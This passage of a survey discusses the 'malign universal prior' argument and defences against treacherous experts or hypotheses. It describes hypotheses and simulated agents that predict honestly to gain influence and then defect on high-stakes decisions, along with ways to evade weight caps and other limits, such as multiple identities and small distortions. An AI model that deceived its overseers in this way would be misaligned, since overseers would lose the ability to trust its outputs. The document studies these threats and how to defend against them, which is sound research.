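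Xu reaches a more alarming conclusion by comparing the agents' 10 to 1,000 bytes with the million or so bytes he thinks it would take to describe the evidence behind an important decision. But those bytes are part of *L*, and the agents' hypothesis must include them too, less the saving *S*.

### A shorter route without the agents

Cohen and Hutter make the same point about location in their reply to Christiano. Their basic argument for the safety of systems that imitate people is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation. They call Christiano's objection the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing all his experiences.

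Their main reply adds a third hypothesis. If agents can save bits by sampling only from important and exploitable places, a program can sample from those places directly. Let *D* be the number of bits needed to state that rule. The total is then *D* + *L* − *S*, which is smaller than the total for the agents' hypothesis whenever *D* is less than *A*. This program contains no agents, so nothing in it plans to deviate.

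Cohen and Hutter think the direct rule is simpler because intelligence alone wouldn't make agents carry out this plan. The agents would also have to ignore the resources it would use, its apparent futility and the fact that they could never check whether it worked. They also argue that if the agents' hypothesis really were the simplest explanation of a stream of data, we should believe something like it about our own lives.

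Christiano had anticipated this kind of rival and argued that describing the universal prior inside one of its own programs takes far more bits than describing a simple universe in which agents will work out the prior themselves. Cohen answered that the agents face the same overhead, since their universe must also support general computation.

Cohen and Hutter make a similar appeal to simplicity against another internal threat, a subroutine that directs the predictor's attention and might seize control of the world to make the predictions more accurate. The subroutine's choices have so far affected only the computation it belongs to. A model in which they affect nothing else fits all its experience and is shorter than one that includes effects on the outside world, so the subroutine probably wouldn't discover that it could act on the world. This argument doesn't cover Christiano's agents,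 who set out to influence other worlds from the start.

### Whether the agents can control the output

In a 2021 essay, Cohen objected that the agents couldn't know how to affect the output. They live in the program's working memory, which gives them no evidence about what the program prints. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally short one prints a 0.

Christiano replied that the agents could try many channels at once. They could write their message in star-sized clumps of matter, in the highest-energy events in their universe, or in an enormous number of copies. Most ways of reading the output would miss it, but most would also miss a camera on Earth, whose data sit in a spot that nobody designed to be easy to find. A program that read the message with the 0s and 1s swapped wouldn't match the real data and would drop out of the mixture. Cohen came to accept that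 the agents would have some influence, but still thought it would be extremely limited and imprecise.

The program also has to start reading after the agents have evolved, and specifying a late starting time could take many bits. But some very large numbers have short descriptions. The program could also wait for an unlikely pattern that the agents could create at a particular spot when they were ready. The true hypothesis needs a similar number of bits to specify when the camera starts recording.

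### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out a problem with the third premise. Nobody in a computable universe can use the universal prior, because it isn't computable. The agents live in such a universe, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it either. At best, they can study people who use an approximation of it.

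The approximation has to run many programs, including the one that contains the agents. The agents' simulation of its users would therefore contain a slower copy of the agents' own world, and that copy would reach the moment when the output is read long after the moment had passed for the agents themselves. A practical approximation would also favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. nostalgebraist concludes that the agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the fast approximations they can reason about.

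One commenter replied that influence doesn't require a full simulation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess what will impress the officials without simulating the whole government. A chess program can play well while treating its opponent's more distant moves as random.

nostalgebraist answered that some approximations change a problem completely, however small the error. Air flowing past a wing is an example, because the thin layer at the surface has a large effect that disappears if we assume there is no friction at all. The commenter then pointed to reflective oracles, a mathematical device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by giving random answers where no definite one would be consistent. Another commenter suspected that any message the agents sent in this setting would come out as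 noise. The participants agreed that they needed a formal model to settle the question, and they didn't have one.

### Rival manipulators

If many civilisations tried to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, and they might foresee this and not bother. Xu replies that weight falls so quickly with length that one simple universe might have most of the influence over any given decision. If a hundred universes had equal influence, the civilisation in each could act with a probability of 1% and receive a hundredth of the gains on average. But the civilisations would have to agree on this without communicating, by predicting one another's reasoning.

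John Wentworth raised a different objection in a review of Xu's essay. With enough data, no computable predictor can do better than the universal prior in any computable world, so agents who keep distorting their output must eventually lose their weight. Christiano answered that the agents could limit their distortions to important decisions where the predictor gets feedback too late or not at all. Wentworth also noted that the guarantee fails if the world depends on the predictor's own output, since that world is no longer computable. He therefore attributes the problem more to certain environments than to the prior itself.

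### A simulation argument

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who also reviewed Xu's essay, thinks the details of Solomonoff's prior matter much less than Xu suggests. In her view, the danger requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the predictor's own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what simulators might want.

She illustrates this with a story about a powerful mind that wizards summon to save their world. The mind wonders why it is this being and not, say, a milkmaid. Simulators would have good reason to simulate the being everyone relies on and little reason to simulate a milkmaid, so the mind concludes it is probably in a simulation and starts serving the simulators. The milkmaid has much less reason to reach that conclusion, even though she lives in the same world.

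Kosoy traces the problem to bridge rules, which connect a description of the physical world to what the predictor observes. Needing these rules greatly lowers the true hypothesis's prior weight, and lowers that of the malign hypotheses less. She is developing a theory whose hypotheses don't need bridge rules, which she says would remove the malign hypotheses' enormous advantage. Christiano doubts that this would be enough. If the malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, the true one is at least 30 bits behind, and he thinks safeguards that compare several leading hypotheses would then fail.

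David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes most of its case without Solomonoff's prior. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether the president will be happier in ten years if humanity fights some aliens or gives in to their demands. The oracle reasons that simulations of this moment take little compute, so most oracles facing the question are probably simulated. It also reasons that the likely simulators favour the aliens and will show it a satisfied president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier if humanity gives in, although in the real world humanity would easily win the war.

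Matolcsi argues that the main mistake is asking for a probability when the decision depends on expected value. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but the choice matters a million times more if it isn't. The real case then contributes about 1,000 times as much to the expected stakes as the simulated case, so humanity should act as if the world is real. This reasoning would protect a decision-maker who knew the stakes in each case, but not one who receives only the oracle's combined forecast, because the forecast doesn't show how much of it comes from simulations. Matolcsi adds that this is unlikely to matter in practice in the near future.

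### What changed Wyeth's mind

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) starts from a similar thought. Wyeth used to believe that if the universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, we should too, so the agents' influence wouldn't count as an attack. Conversations with other researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, convinced him that the prior makes a mistake. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it and runs on some physical device, but this knowledge isn't built into the universal prior. The prior allows for data from inside a star or a dust cloud on the same terms as data from a robot's camera. Being inside a robot is therefore surprising under the prior, and the agents' hypothesis can explain it.

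He quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both worlds have the same laws of physics:

- real predictor = laws + our world's starting conditions + pointer to the predictor
- simulated predictor = laws + the agents' starting conditions + pointer to the simulation

Both totals include the length of the physical laws, so the laws cancel in the comparison. If the agents' civilisation arises naturally from its starting conditions, the program doesn't have to describe its technology or plans, and the two totals could be close. Wyeth previously thought that the agents' pointer must be at least as long as ours, since it also has to pick out our planet. He now accepts that much of the information needed to do this adds nothing to the program's length, because the agents care only about places with decision-makers.

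Dai argues that running a trillion simulations would give the simulated predictors far more weight than the real one. Wyeth denies that the copies multiply this weight by a trillion. Picking out one simulation among a trillion generally takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the advantage of having so many.

Wyeth still doubts the argument because it requires so much to be true of the agents' world:

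- It has to be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit.
- They need enough computing power to run many simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with similar civilisations that they can't fully predict.

Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. There are only so many short descriptions, so moments that are easy to specify eventually become rare. Each one that passes without interference gives the predictor more evidence that nobody will interfere. The fading could take a very long time, though, and Dai suggests that simulators could keep restarting from an untouched copy. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

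### Penalising running time

A speed prior could help defend against such hypotheses, because simulating a universe takes a huge number of steps. At one bit per doubling of running time, a program that needs 10^100 steps gets a penalty of about 332 bits. The true hypothesis also gets a large penalty if it simulates our universe from the beginning, so only the difference in running time matters. If the agents' program takes 10^30 times as long, it loses about 100 bits relative to the true hypothesis, more than the savings of up to 90 bits estimated above. The agents could reduce this penalty by inferring what happens in our world without simulating it in detail.

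A strong enough time penalty would eliminate both programs. One commenter on Xu's essay calculated that a computer testing one program per atom every Planck time (the shortest meaningful interval in physics) until the end of the universe could test only programs of up to about 800 bits. Any real predictor would have to rely on efficient approximations of the world, and the danger would then come from agents inside those approximations. Xu cites Evan Hubinger's argument that fast programs can be dangerous too. For instance, a quick way to classify images may be to search for a neural network and then use it, and that network may have aims of its own.

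Christiano himself thinks the universal prior's malignity is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself uses its computing power badly, which developers would want to avoid anyway. Kosoy replies that a predictor can reason about what the agents would do without running them, just as people can. She expects speed priors and neural networks to be vulnerable for that reason.

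### Constants that nobody has computed

In their 2021 exchange, Cohen gave Christiano rough estimates for each part of the count, with ranges. He was 50% confident that his estimates would fall within these ranges after another hour of thought.

| Part of the description | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve in a simple world | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started by then | 18 | 10–30 |
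| The agents guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents' hypothesis (*A*)** | **96** | – |
| **Direct rule for sampling important data (*D*)** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct rule is 66 bits shorter, so it would have about 10^20 times the weight. Cohen later lowered the third estimate to 25 bits, which still leaves a gap of 51.

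Christiano objected to the first three rows. A program could search through many worlds for the kind of message agents would leave, and he thought this would be simpler than searching for important predictions. Cohen agreed it would save a lot of bits, but guessed that the two kinds of search would differ by only 8 to 15 bits.

Suppose the search for messages takes 15 bits instead of 30. Adding the 20 bits in the fourth and fifth rows makes the agents' hypothesis 5 bits longer than the direct rule, with 1/32 of its weight. But those 20 bits assume that only about one civilisation in a million carries out the plan, which Christiano found surprisingly few. If one in a hundred did, those rows would add only about 7 bits, and the agents' hypothesis would be about 8 bits shorter than the direct rule, with about 256 times its weight. Nobody has written either program, and their lengths would also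 depend on the programming language.

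## Rules that limit what past success can buy

Even if an operator can't tell whether an expert is honest or waiting to lie, the operator can limit how much influence the expert gains from a good record. Some rules limit how long past results count, some cap the weight of any one expert, and some limit the harm an expert can do relative to the good it has done. Each rule also holds back experts that deserve their influence.

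### Forgetting

One way to shorten the life of a record is Fixed Share, the method mentioned earlier for matching a sequence of experts that may switch. Herbster and Warmuth introduced it in 1995, according to *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010). After the usual update, every expert pays a fraction *s* of its weight into a pool, which the ensemble divides equally among all *n* experts:

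new weight = (1 − *s*) × updated weight + *s*/*n*

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues write the rule in this form in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012). *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* gives the original version, in which each expert shares only with the others. This makes almost no difference when *n* is large. Under logarithmic loss, setting *s* to 0 gives an ordinary Bayesian mixture, and setting it to 1 keeps the weights fixed (*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, 2013).

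A related method sets a minimum weight of *s*/*n*. If a component's weight would fall below that, the method raises it to the minimum and scales the others down. Otherwise, it leaves the weights unchanged.

Take the earlier example of 100 experts with η = 0.5, where the leader errs in 10% of rounds and the rivals in 20%, and let *s* be 0.01. With a floor, the leader can climb to 99% of the weight. Under Fixed Share it settles at about 80%, where the weight it gains from better accuracy roughly balances the 1% of its weight that it puts into the pool every round. More generally, the rivals together keep a share of roughly *s*/(ηΔ), if that is well below one. The table uses average losses to show how long the leader keeps its majority once it starts to err in every round.

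| Rule | After 1,000 good rounds | After 10,000 good rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 114 bad rounds | 1,240 bad rounds |
| Floor of 0.01% on every weight | 12 bad rounds | 12 bad rounds |
| Fixed Share with *s* = 0.01 | 4 bad rounds | 4 bad rounds |

Under both forgetting rules, the length of the record stops mattering once the leader has reached its maximum share.

Fixed Share also comes with a guarantee. Against any sequence of experts that switches *m* times in *T* rounds, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues prove that

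regret ≤ (ln *n*)/η + η*T*/8 + (*m*/η) × ln(*n*/*s*) + ((*T* − 1 − *m*)/η) × ln(1/(1 − *s*))

Over 1,000 rounds of the example, if the best expert never changes, the limit is 92 with forgetting and 72 without it. Each change of best expert adds about 18 to the limit with forgetting.

The added loss depends on how the ensemble combines its experts. Under Hedge, the 20% of the weight that stays with the rivals acts like the fixed reserve described earlier and adds 0.02 to the loss per round. Under a weighted vote, it adds nothing, because a leader with 80% of the weight still decides every round.

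### How quickly a liar recovers

Forgetting erases bad records as well as good ones. Suppose a malicious leader knows every outcome and predicts correctly except when it chooses to lie. Under Fixed Share, its weight settles at about 90%. It can then lie six times in a row before it loses its majority, at which point its weight is about 40%. Five accurate rounds restore a bare majority, and about 34 bring its weight back to 85%.

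The difference is larger after a long run of lies. Without forgetting, an expert that lied 1,000 times in a row would have made about 800 more errors than each rival and would need about 4,000 perfect rounds to catch up. Under Fixed Share, it would need about 75 perfect rounds to regain a majority of the weight, because its weight never falls below 0.01% and its recovery from there depends only on its new record.

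Forgetting therefore works best against ordinary dominance, in which a once-good expert goes bad and stays bad. It has little effect on an expert that lies only in rare, high-stakes rounds. Such an expert starts each of those rounds with about 90% of the weight, still has about 85% after the lie, and then has many ordinary rounds to recover.

### A ceiling on any one weight

A ceiling on weights takes effect before any harm occurs. After each update, the operator cuts any weight above the ceiling *c* to *c* and distributes the excess among the other experts. A ceiling of 0.4 prevents any single expert from controlling a majority vote, however good its record. If the ensemble averages forecasts, one expert's deliberately false forecast can move the output by at most 0.4 of the forecast range.

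The right ceiling on an expert's weight depends on the decision. The town that evacuates when the combined probability of a flood passes 10% would need a ceiling below 0.1 to stop one expert from triggering an evacuation alone. If the ensemble instead follows one expert each round, chosen at random in proportion to weight, an expert at a ceiling of 0.4 still decides two rounds in five on average.

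The cost when one expert really is best depends on the others' errors. In the example, a ceiling of 0.4 under Hedge adds 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the loss per round, or 60 errors per 1,000 rounds. In a vote, the cost can be higher or lower:

- If the rivals all err in the same rounds, they act as one expert with 60% of the weight. The vote then errs in 20% of rounds instead of the leader's 10%, which is 100 extra errors per 1,000 rounds.
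- If the rivals err independently and share their 60% equally, the vote errs in only about 8% of rounds. Lowering the ceiling to 0.3 would reduce this to about 0.2%, because the rivals could then nearly always outvote the leader when it was wrong.

So a ceiling can improve accuracy when the experts' errors are independent. The multiplicative update can't discover this, because it scores each expert alone.

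A floor on the rivals' weights also caps the leader's weight, but it is an inefficient way to impose a low cap. To hold the leader to half the weight, *s* would have to be about 0.5. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues prove a guarantee for the floor that includes a term of *sT*, so it would then allow an extra loss of 0.5 per round, about what a forecaster would lose by guessing.

A simpler way around a ceiling is to enter the ensemble under two names. With a ceiling of 0.4, the two entries can together hold 80% of the weight, because both can make the same accurate predictions and so earn the same record.

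### Influence that an expert has to earn

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) presents a rule to counter attackers with many identities. Recommender systems use people's ratings to predict what someone else will like, which gives sellers a reason to fake ratings. On the article site Digg, a side market emerged where people could pay for high ratings.

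The Influence Limiter makes predictions for one target person at a time. Raters arrive in sequence, and each rating changes the prediction. If the target later rates the item, the system can calculate how much each rater's change raised or lowered the error. It limits each rater's influence so that the most harm their next rating could do is no greater than their net contribution so far, plus a small constant *c*/*n*.

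For a convex loss between 0 and 1, such as squared error, the rule can take this form:

influence = credit, or 1 if the credit is higher

new credit = old credit + influence × (loss before the rating − loss if the rating had counted in full)

An influence of 0.2 moves the prediction a fifth of the way to where the rating would take it at full influence. Every rater starts with a credit of *c*/*n*. The worst possible rating would raise the loss by 1 at full influence, so it lowers the rater's credit by the rater's influence, which is never more than that credit. Credit therefore can't become negative, and the harm a rater does can't exceed the good it has done by more than *c*/*n*.

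An attacker with *n* identities can then do at most *n* × *c*/*n* = *c* of total net damage across all items, however the identities coordinate their ratings. This limit holds regardless of how many raters are honest. Resnick and Sami also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly.

The limit also reduces the influence of new honest raters. Suppose *c* is 1, *n* is 1,000, and an honest rater's ratings would each reduce the loss by 0.1 if they counted in full. The rater starts with an influence of 0.001, which grows by 10% per item, so it takes 73 items to reach full influence. Over those items, the system misses out on a total loss reduction of about 6. To withstand a million identities, each rater would have to start with a millionth of full influence. Reaching full influence would then take 145 items, and the missed loss reduction would be about 13.5.

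Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest rater grows only with the logarithm of *n*/*c*, and that any equally robust system must lose about this much in the worst case. An attacker can submit random ratings, and no system can reliably tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings from both. A system that was robust against an unlimited number of identities would have to ignore every rater.

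### Spending credit when the stakes are high

Under the Influence Limiter, an expert can still be accurate for a long time and then lie, but the lie can do no more recorded damage than the expert's earlier accuracy prevented, plus *c*/*n*. If the recorded loss ignores stakes, an expert could build up credit on low-stakes forecasts and then use it to lie about a high-stakes one.

The rule can work better if the operator knows the stakes before the round. Suppose an expert has a credit of 10 and the next round matters a thousand times more than usual. The worst rating could do 1,000 units of damage, so the same principle would limit the expert's influence to 10/1,000, or 1%. But an honest expert with the same credit would also have only 1% influence in the round where its advice was most valuable, and it would have to prevent 1,000 units of loss before it could have full influence.

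Resnick and Sami's damage bound covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might also submit a rating to change how the system interprets later ones. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater threat in recommender systems than in markets, because an attacker who knows the prediction algorithm can easily anticipate these effects.

A second gap is that the target may never try an item with a low predicted rating, which leaves no feedback to show whether the prediction was wrong. *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice* (Kutty and Sami, 2010) handles this by occasionally raising a low prediction to get that feedback.

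Kutty and Sami (2011), in *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets*, give each identity a budget and allow for attackers who plan ahead, including those who submit good data now to do more harm later. They limit the total difference in logarithmic score between their method and an ideal system that knows who is honest. The limit requires honest participants to report random samples from the true distribution, and the system to learn that distribution's parameters after each item. Participants profit only by improving the forecast, so an attacker can't build up a budget by repeating what others have already reported.

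### Markets in which wealth is weight

A prediction market imposes a budget without a separate rule, since traders can't bet money they don't have. A share in an event pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its price serves as a probability. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied traders who follow the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. A trader who believes the probability is *p* when the price is *q* bets this fraction of their wealth on the event:

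(*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *p* is below *q*, the trader bets (*q* − *p*)/*q* against it. Scale the traders' wealth so that it sums to one. The amounts that traders want to buy and sell then match at exactly one price:

price = sum over traders of (wealth × belief)

Suppose Ann has 80% of the money and believes the probability of rain is 70%, and Ben has 20% and believes it is 20%. The price is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Ann bets a quarter of her wealth on rain and Ben bets two thirds of his against it, which comes to a third of a share each. After the outcome,

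new wealth = old wealth × (probability the trader gave to the outcome ÷ probability the price gave to it)

Ann has 0.8 × 0.7/0.6, or 93%, of the money if it rains and 60% if it doesn't. This is Bayes' rule, with wealth as the prior and posterior. The market's total logarithmic loss is therefore at most ln(1/*w*) more than any trader's, where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth, as in a Bayesian mixture.

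One bettor can also take over a market of Kelly bettors, just as one component can take over a Bayesian mixture. Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which Beygelzimer and colleagues show is equivalent to moving one's belief towards the market price. They simulated 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. Wealth stayed more evenly spread than under full Kelly betting. The effect was also similar to forgetting, because the price followed recent outcomes more than old ones, as if each round counted 4% less than the one after it.

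### What it costs to distort a price

A rich trader can move the price by betting as if it held a false belief. Suppose the true probability is 50% in every round and every other trader knows this, but the rich trader bets as if the probability were 90%.

| Rich trader's initial share of wealth | Price in the first round | Expected loss in the first round, as a share of its wealth | Typical time until it has half the money |
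|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.86 | 12% | 4 rounds |
| 99% | 0.896 | 1.7% | 9 rounds |
| 99.9% | 0.8996 | 0.2% | 14 rounds |

A richer trader loses less on each distortion, because the others have little money to bet against it. A trader with 99.9% of the wealth can set the price almost alone and lose only about 0.2% of its money the first time. Its losses go to the other traders, who then bet more against it. It could keep up a smaller distortion for much longer, as could a treacherous hypothesis that shifts its probabilities only slightly.

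Beygelzimer and colleagues' results assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price. A trader who wants to influence a decision violates that assumption. Such a trader can eventually lose all their money in the market, but they may value the decision more than the money.

### Budgets in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The traders are computer programs that see all the prices so far and place orders. The prices satisfy the paper's main criterion if no trader that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

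The algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader". Each day, it looks for prices at which the supertrader would gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. Arbital's *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* describes these as the trader's fair prices, at which it mostly abstains from betting.

This would fail if traders could lose without limit, because one trader's endless losses could hide another's endless gains in the combined total. The algorithm therefore runs copies of each trader with different budgets. Before each trade, it calculates the copy's worst possible result in any world consistent with what has been proved so far. If the loss could exceed the budget, it scales the trade down. It also multiplies the trades of trader number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars by 2^(−*k*−*b*), so the most that copy can lose is

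*b* × 2^(−*k*−*b*) dollars

This totals $2 across all traders and budgets. The multiplier acts as a prior by giving traders later in the list less initial influence.

Profits count towards what a trader can afford to lose, so a successful trader can place larger orders. Suppose a trader can afford to lose $10 and buys shares to keep prices at 80 cents for statements that turn out to be true half the time. It loses an average of 30 cents per share. If the others sell it one share a day and every statement is settled immediately, its money lasts about 33 days. If the statements take years to settle, it can buy only 12 shares before it has to stop, because the algorithm assumes that every unsettled share could turn out to be worthless, so each purchase ties up the full 80 cents.

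But a trader holding up the price loses money only if someone sells to it. If no other trader has the budget to sell at 80 cents, the price can stay there without any trades. As with Kelly bettors, the protection depends on rivals still having money.

The criterion rules out some permanent distortions. If prices stayed too high forever in a pattern that a fast program could recognise, and the statements were eventually settled, a program could keep selling at those prices and make unlimited profits. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they take effect. The criterion therefore sets no deadline for correcting a distortion, and a price could still be wrong on the day someone uses it for an important decision.

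### Making honesty the best way to gain weight

Some experts want influence, perhaps because a high rating brings them customers. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows that the usual weight update can reward these experts for misreporting their beliefs.

Suppose an expert thinks the chance of rain is 49%, and the ensemble uses absolute loss. If the expert reports 49%, its expected loss is 0.4998. If it reports 0%, its expected loss is 0.49, so it keeps more weight on average by exaggerating. Suppose a second expert with equal weight is certain of rain. Their true beliefs average 74.5%, but they report 0% and 100%, so the vote is tied.

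Under squared error, an expert minimises its expected loss by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. If the operator has to minimise absolute loss, which is not proper, Roughgarden and Schrijvers suggest using a proper loss to update the weights. In the long run, their best deterministic method has at most about 3.41 times the best expert's loss, and their best randomised method has at most about 2.62 times. With honest experts, the standard methods achieve factors of 2 and 1 respectively. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also prove that when experts are selfish, no natural algorithm can make average regret under absolute loss go to zero.

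Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that experts care about their share of the total weight, and that rescaling the weights gives them a new reason to misreport, even with squared error. Consider a version of their example with 100 equally weighted experts and η = 0.5. Ninety-nine experts forecast no chance of rain, and the last believes the chance is 50%. The last expert maximises its expected share by reporting about 66%. If it rains, the others lose half their weight, so any weight the last expert keeps gives it a larger share than the same weight would if it stayed dry.

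Their solution, Weighted-Score Update, avoids rescaling:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

The shares always sum to one, and an expert's new share falls linearly with its own loss. With a proper loss, an expert therefore maximizes its expected share by reporting what it believes. Regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *n*) for *n* experts over *T* rounds, or about 136 for 100 experts and 1,000 rounds. This bound is almost three times the one for Hedge, but on forecasts from a contest run by the website FiveThirtyEight, the regret was almost the same as that of standard multiplicative weights.

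The honesty proof covers experts who care only about their share in the next round. For experts who look further ahead, Freeman and colleagues identify another algorithm, ELF-X, that keeps honesty optimal. Its average regret shrank in their simulations.

These proofs don't cover an expert that wants a particular wrong decision. They show that lying reduces an expert's expected weight, but this expert may accept that loss to get the decision. It would also have good reason to report honestly until then, because honesty is the best way to gain the weight it needs.

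The reduction can be very small. Under Weighted-Score Update with the learning rate η set for 1,000 rounds, suppose an expert has 90% of the weight and the others have an average loss of 0.2. If the expert makes a completely false forecast, its share falls from 0.900 to 0.895, and four perfect forecasts would restore it. A higher learning rate would increase the penalty but also speed up the recovery.

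## Acting only where the leading hypotheses agree

The rules so far limit how much weight a hypothesis can earn from a good record, but the weights still determine the output. A ceiling on each hypothesis's weight doesn't help if many hypotheses defect together. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) instead has the system act by itself only to the extent that all the leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise ask a trusted human.

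### How the imitator chooses

The system, or imitator, learns to act as a particular person would. This person is the demonstrator, and each hypothesis gives the probability that the demonstrator would take each possible action. In every round, the imitator follows four steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Go down the list and keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least α (alpha) times the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
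3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. Choose an action with these probabilities. They may add up to less than one, and the imitator queries the demonstrator with the probability left over.

The probability of a query is therefore

θ = 1 − sum over actions of (lowest probability among the kept hypotheses)

After a query, the demonstrator chooses the action, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It doesn't update after its own actions, because those aren't evidence of what the demonstrator would have done. The imitator never keeps more than 1/α hypotheses. With a smaller α it keeps more hypotheses, which makes it safer but leads to more queries.

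### How one hypothesis can block the rest

Suppose only two hypotheses remain, and the treacherous one is ahead of the true one by 1,024 to 1. With α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps both, because the true hypothesis still has about 0.1% of the weight. While the two make the same predictions, their relative weights don't change and the imitator acts without asking. Then the treacherous hypothesis defects:

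| | Weight | Probability of action X | Probability of action Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treacherous hypothesis | 99.9% | 1 | 0 |
| True hypothesis | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest probability | – | 0 | 0 |

Neither action has any probability left, so the imitator is certain to query the demonstrator. The demonstrator chooses Y, and the treacherous hypothesis loses all its weight, whereas a weighted vote would have chosen X.

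Weight here only determines whether a hypothesis is kept. A kept hypothesis with 0.1% of the weight can block an action as effectively as one with 99.9%. But if α were 0.01, the imitator would have dropped the true hypothesis and taken action X without asking.

Smaller disagreements block less. Suppose the demonstrator takes X half the time and the treacherous hypothesis gives it 60%. The lowest probabilities are 50% for X and 40% for Y, so the imitator queries 10% of the time. The demonstrator chooses X in half of those rounds, which brings the total for X to 55%. In general, while the true hypothesis is in the kept set,

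probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × demonstrator's probability of that action

An action the demonstrator would never take therefore stays impossible. But a treacherous hypothesis that shifts its probabilities slightly can stay in the kept set for a long time, because the imitator learns only from queries. The table continues the example until the treacherous hypothesis drops out.

| Probability the treacherous hypothesis gives X | Query probability (θ) | Rounds until it drops out | Extra X actions | Sum of θ³ |
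|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 7,900 | 400 | 8 |
| 51% | 1% | 8.1 million | 40,000 | 8 |

The same two shifts produced only about 34 and 350 extra outputs in the ordinary mixture described earlier, which received the true outcome in every round. The imitator blocks large defections, with the tradeoff that it is slow to detect small ones.

### The guarantees

The last column of the table suggests why the main theorem about queries concerns the cube of θ. The evidence from one query grows with the square of the disagreement, and the chance of making that query adds a third factor. If *w* is the prior of the true hypothesis and there are *A* possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

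expected sum of θ³ over all rounds ≤ *A* × (24/*w* + 12)/α³

The limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so queries become rarer, though they don't have to stop. If θ were 1/√*t* in round *t*, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds.

A second theorem covers the risk of dropping the true hypothesis:

P(true hypothesis always stays in the kept set) ≥ 1 − α/*w*

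This holds because 1 divided by the true hypothesis's posterior never rises on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls to a hundredth of the prior is at most 1%.

If the true hypothesis stays in the kept set, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of outcomes under the imitator and under the demonstrator grows no faster than *t*^(2/3) over *t* rounds, so its average per round goes to zero.

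The last theorem concerns bad events of any kind. Let *p* be the probability that such an event happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis is in the kept set, and let *S* be the limit on the sum of θ³. Then

demonstrator's probability of the event ≥ *p* × e^(−(*St*²/*p*)^(1/3))

So if an event is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, it must also be unlikely under the imitator. This theorem and the one on divergence assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. Vanessa Kosoy has pointed out that a person's action and a machine's are not physically identical, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

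All the theorems require the true hypothesis to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. An operator also has to estimate *w* to set α. For a 99% chance of keeping the true hypothesis, α has to be at most *w*/100, and the limit on queries then grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible.

### A test with fussy clients

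Their toy experiment is much more encouraging than the theorems. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. She answers each request with four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a yes on each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses. Clients quit if a wrong set of probabilities ever fits their recommendations more than 100 times better than the right one.

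With α = 10^−14, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 (2^15) rounds, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Requests arrive in three eighths of rounds, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone. It was often very cautious. In round 1,000 of one run, it gave one combination of features a probability of 0.11, while the demonstrator's probability was 0.22.

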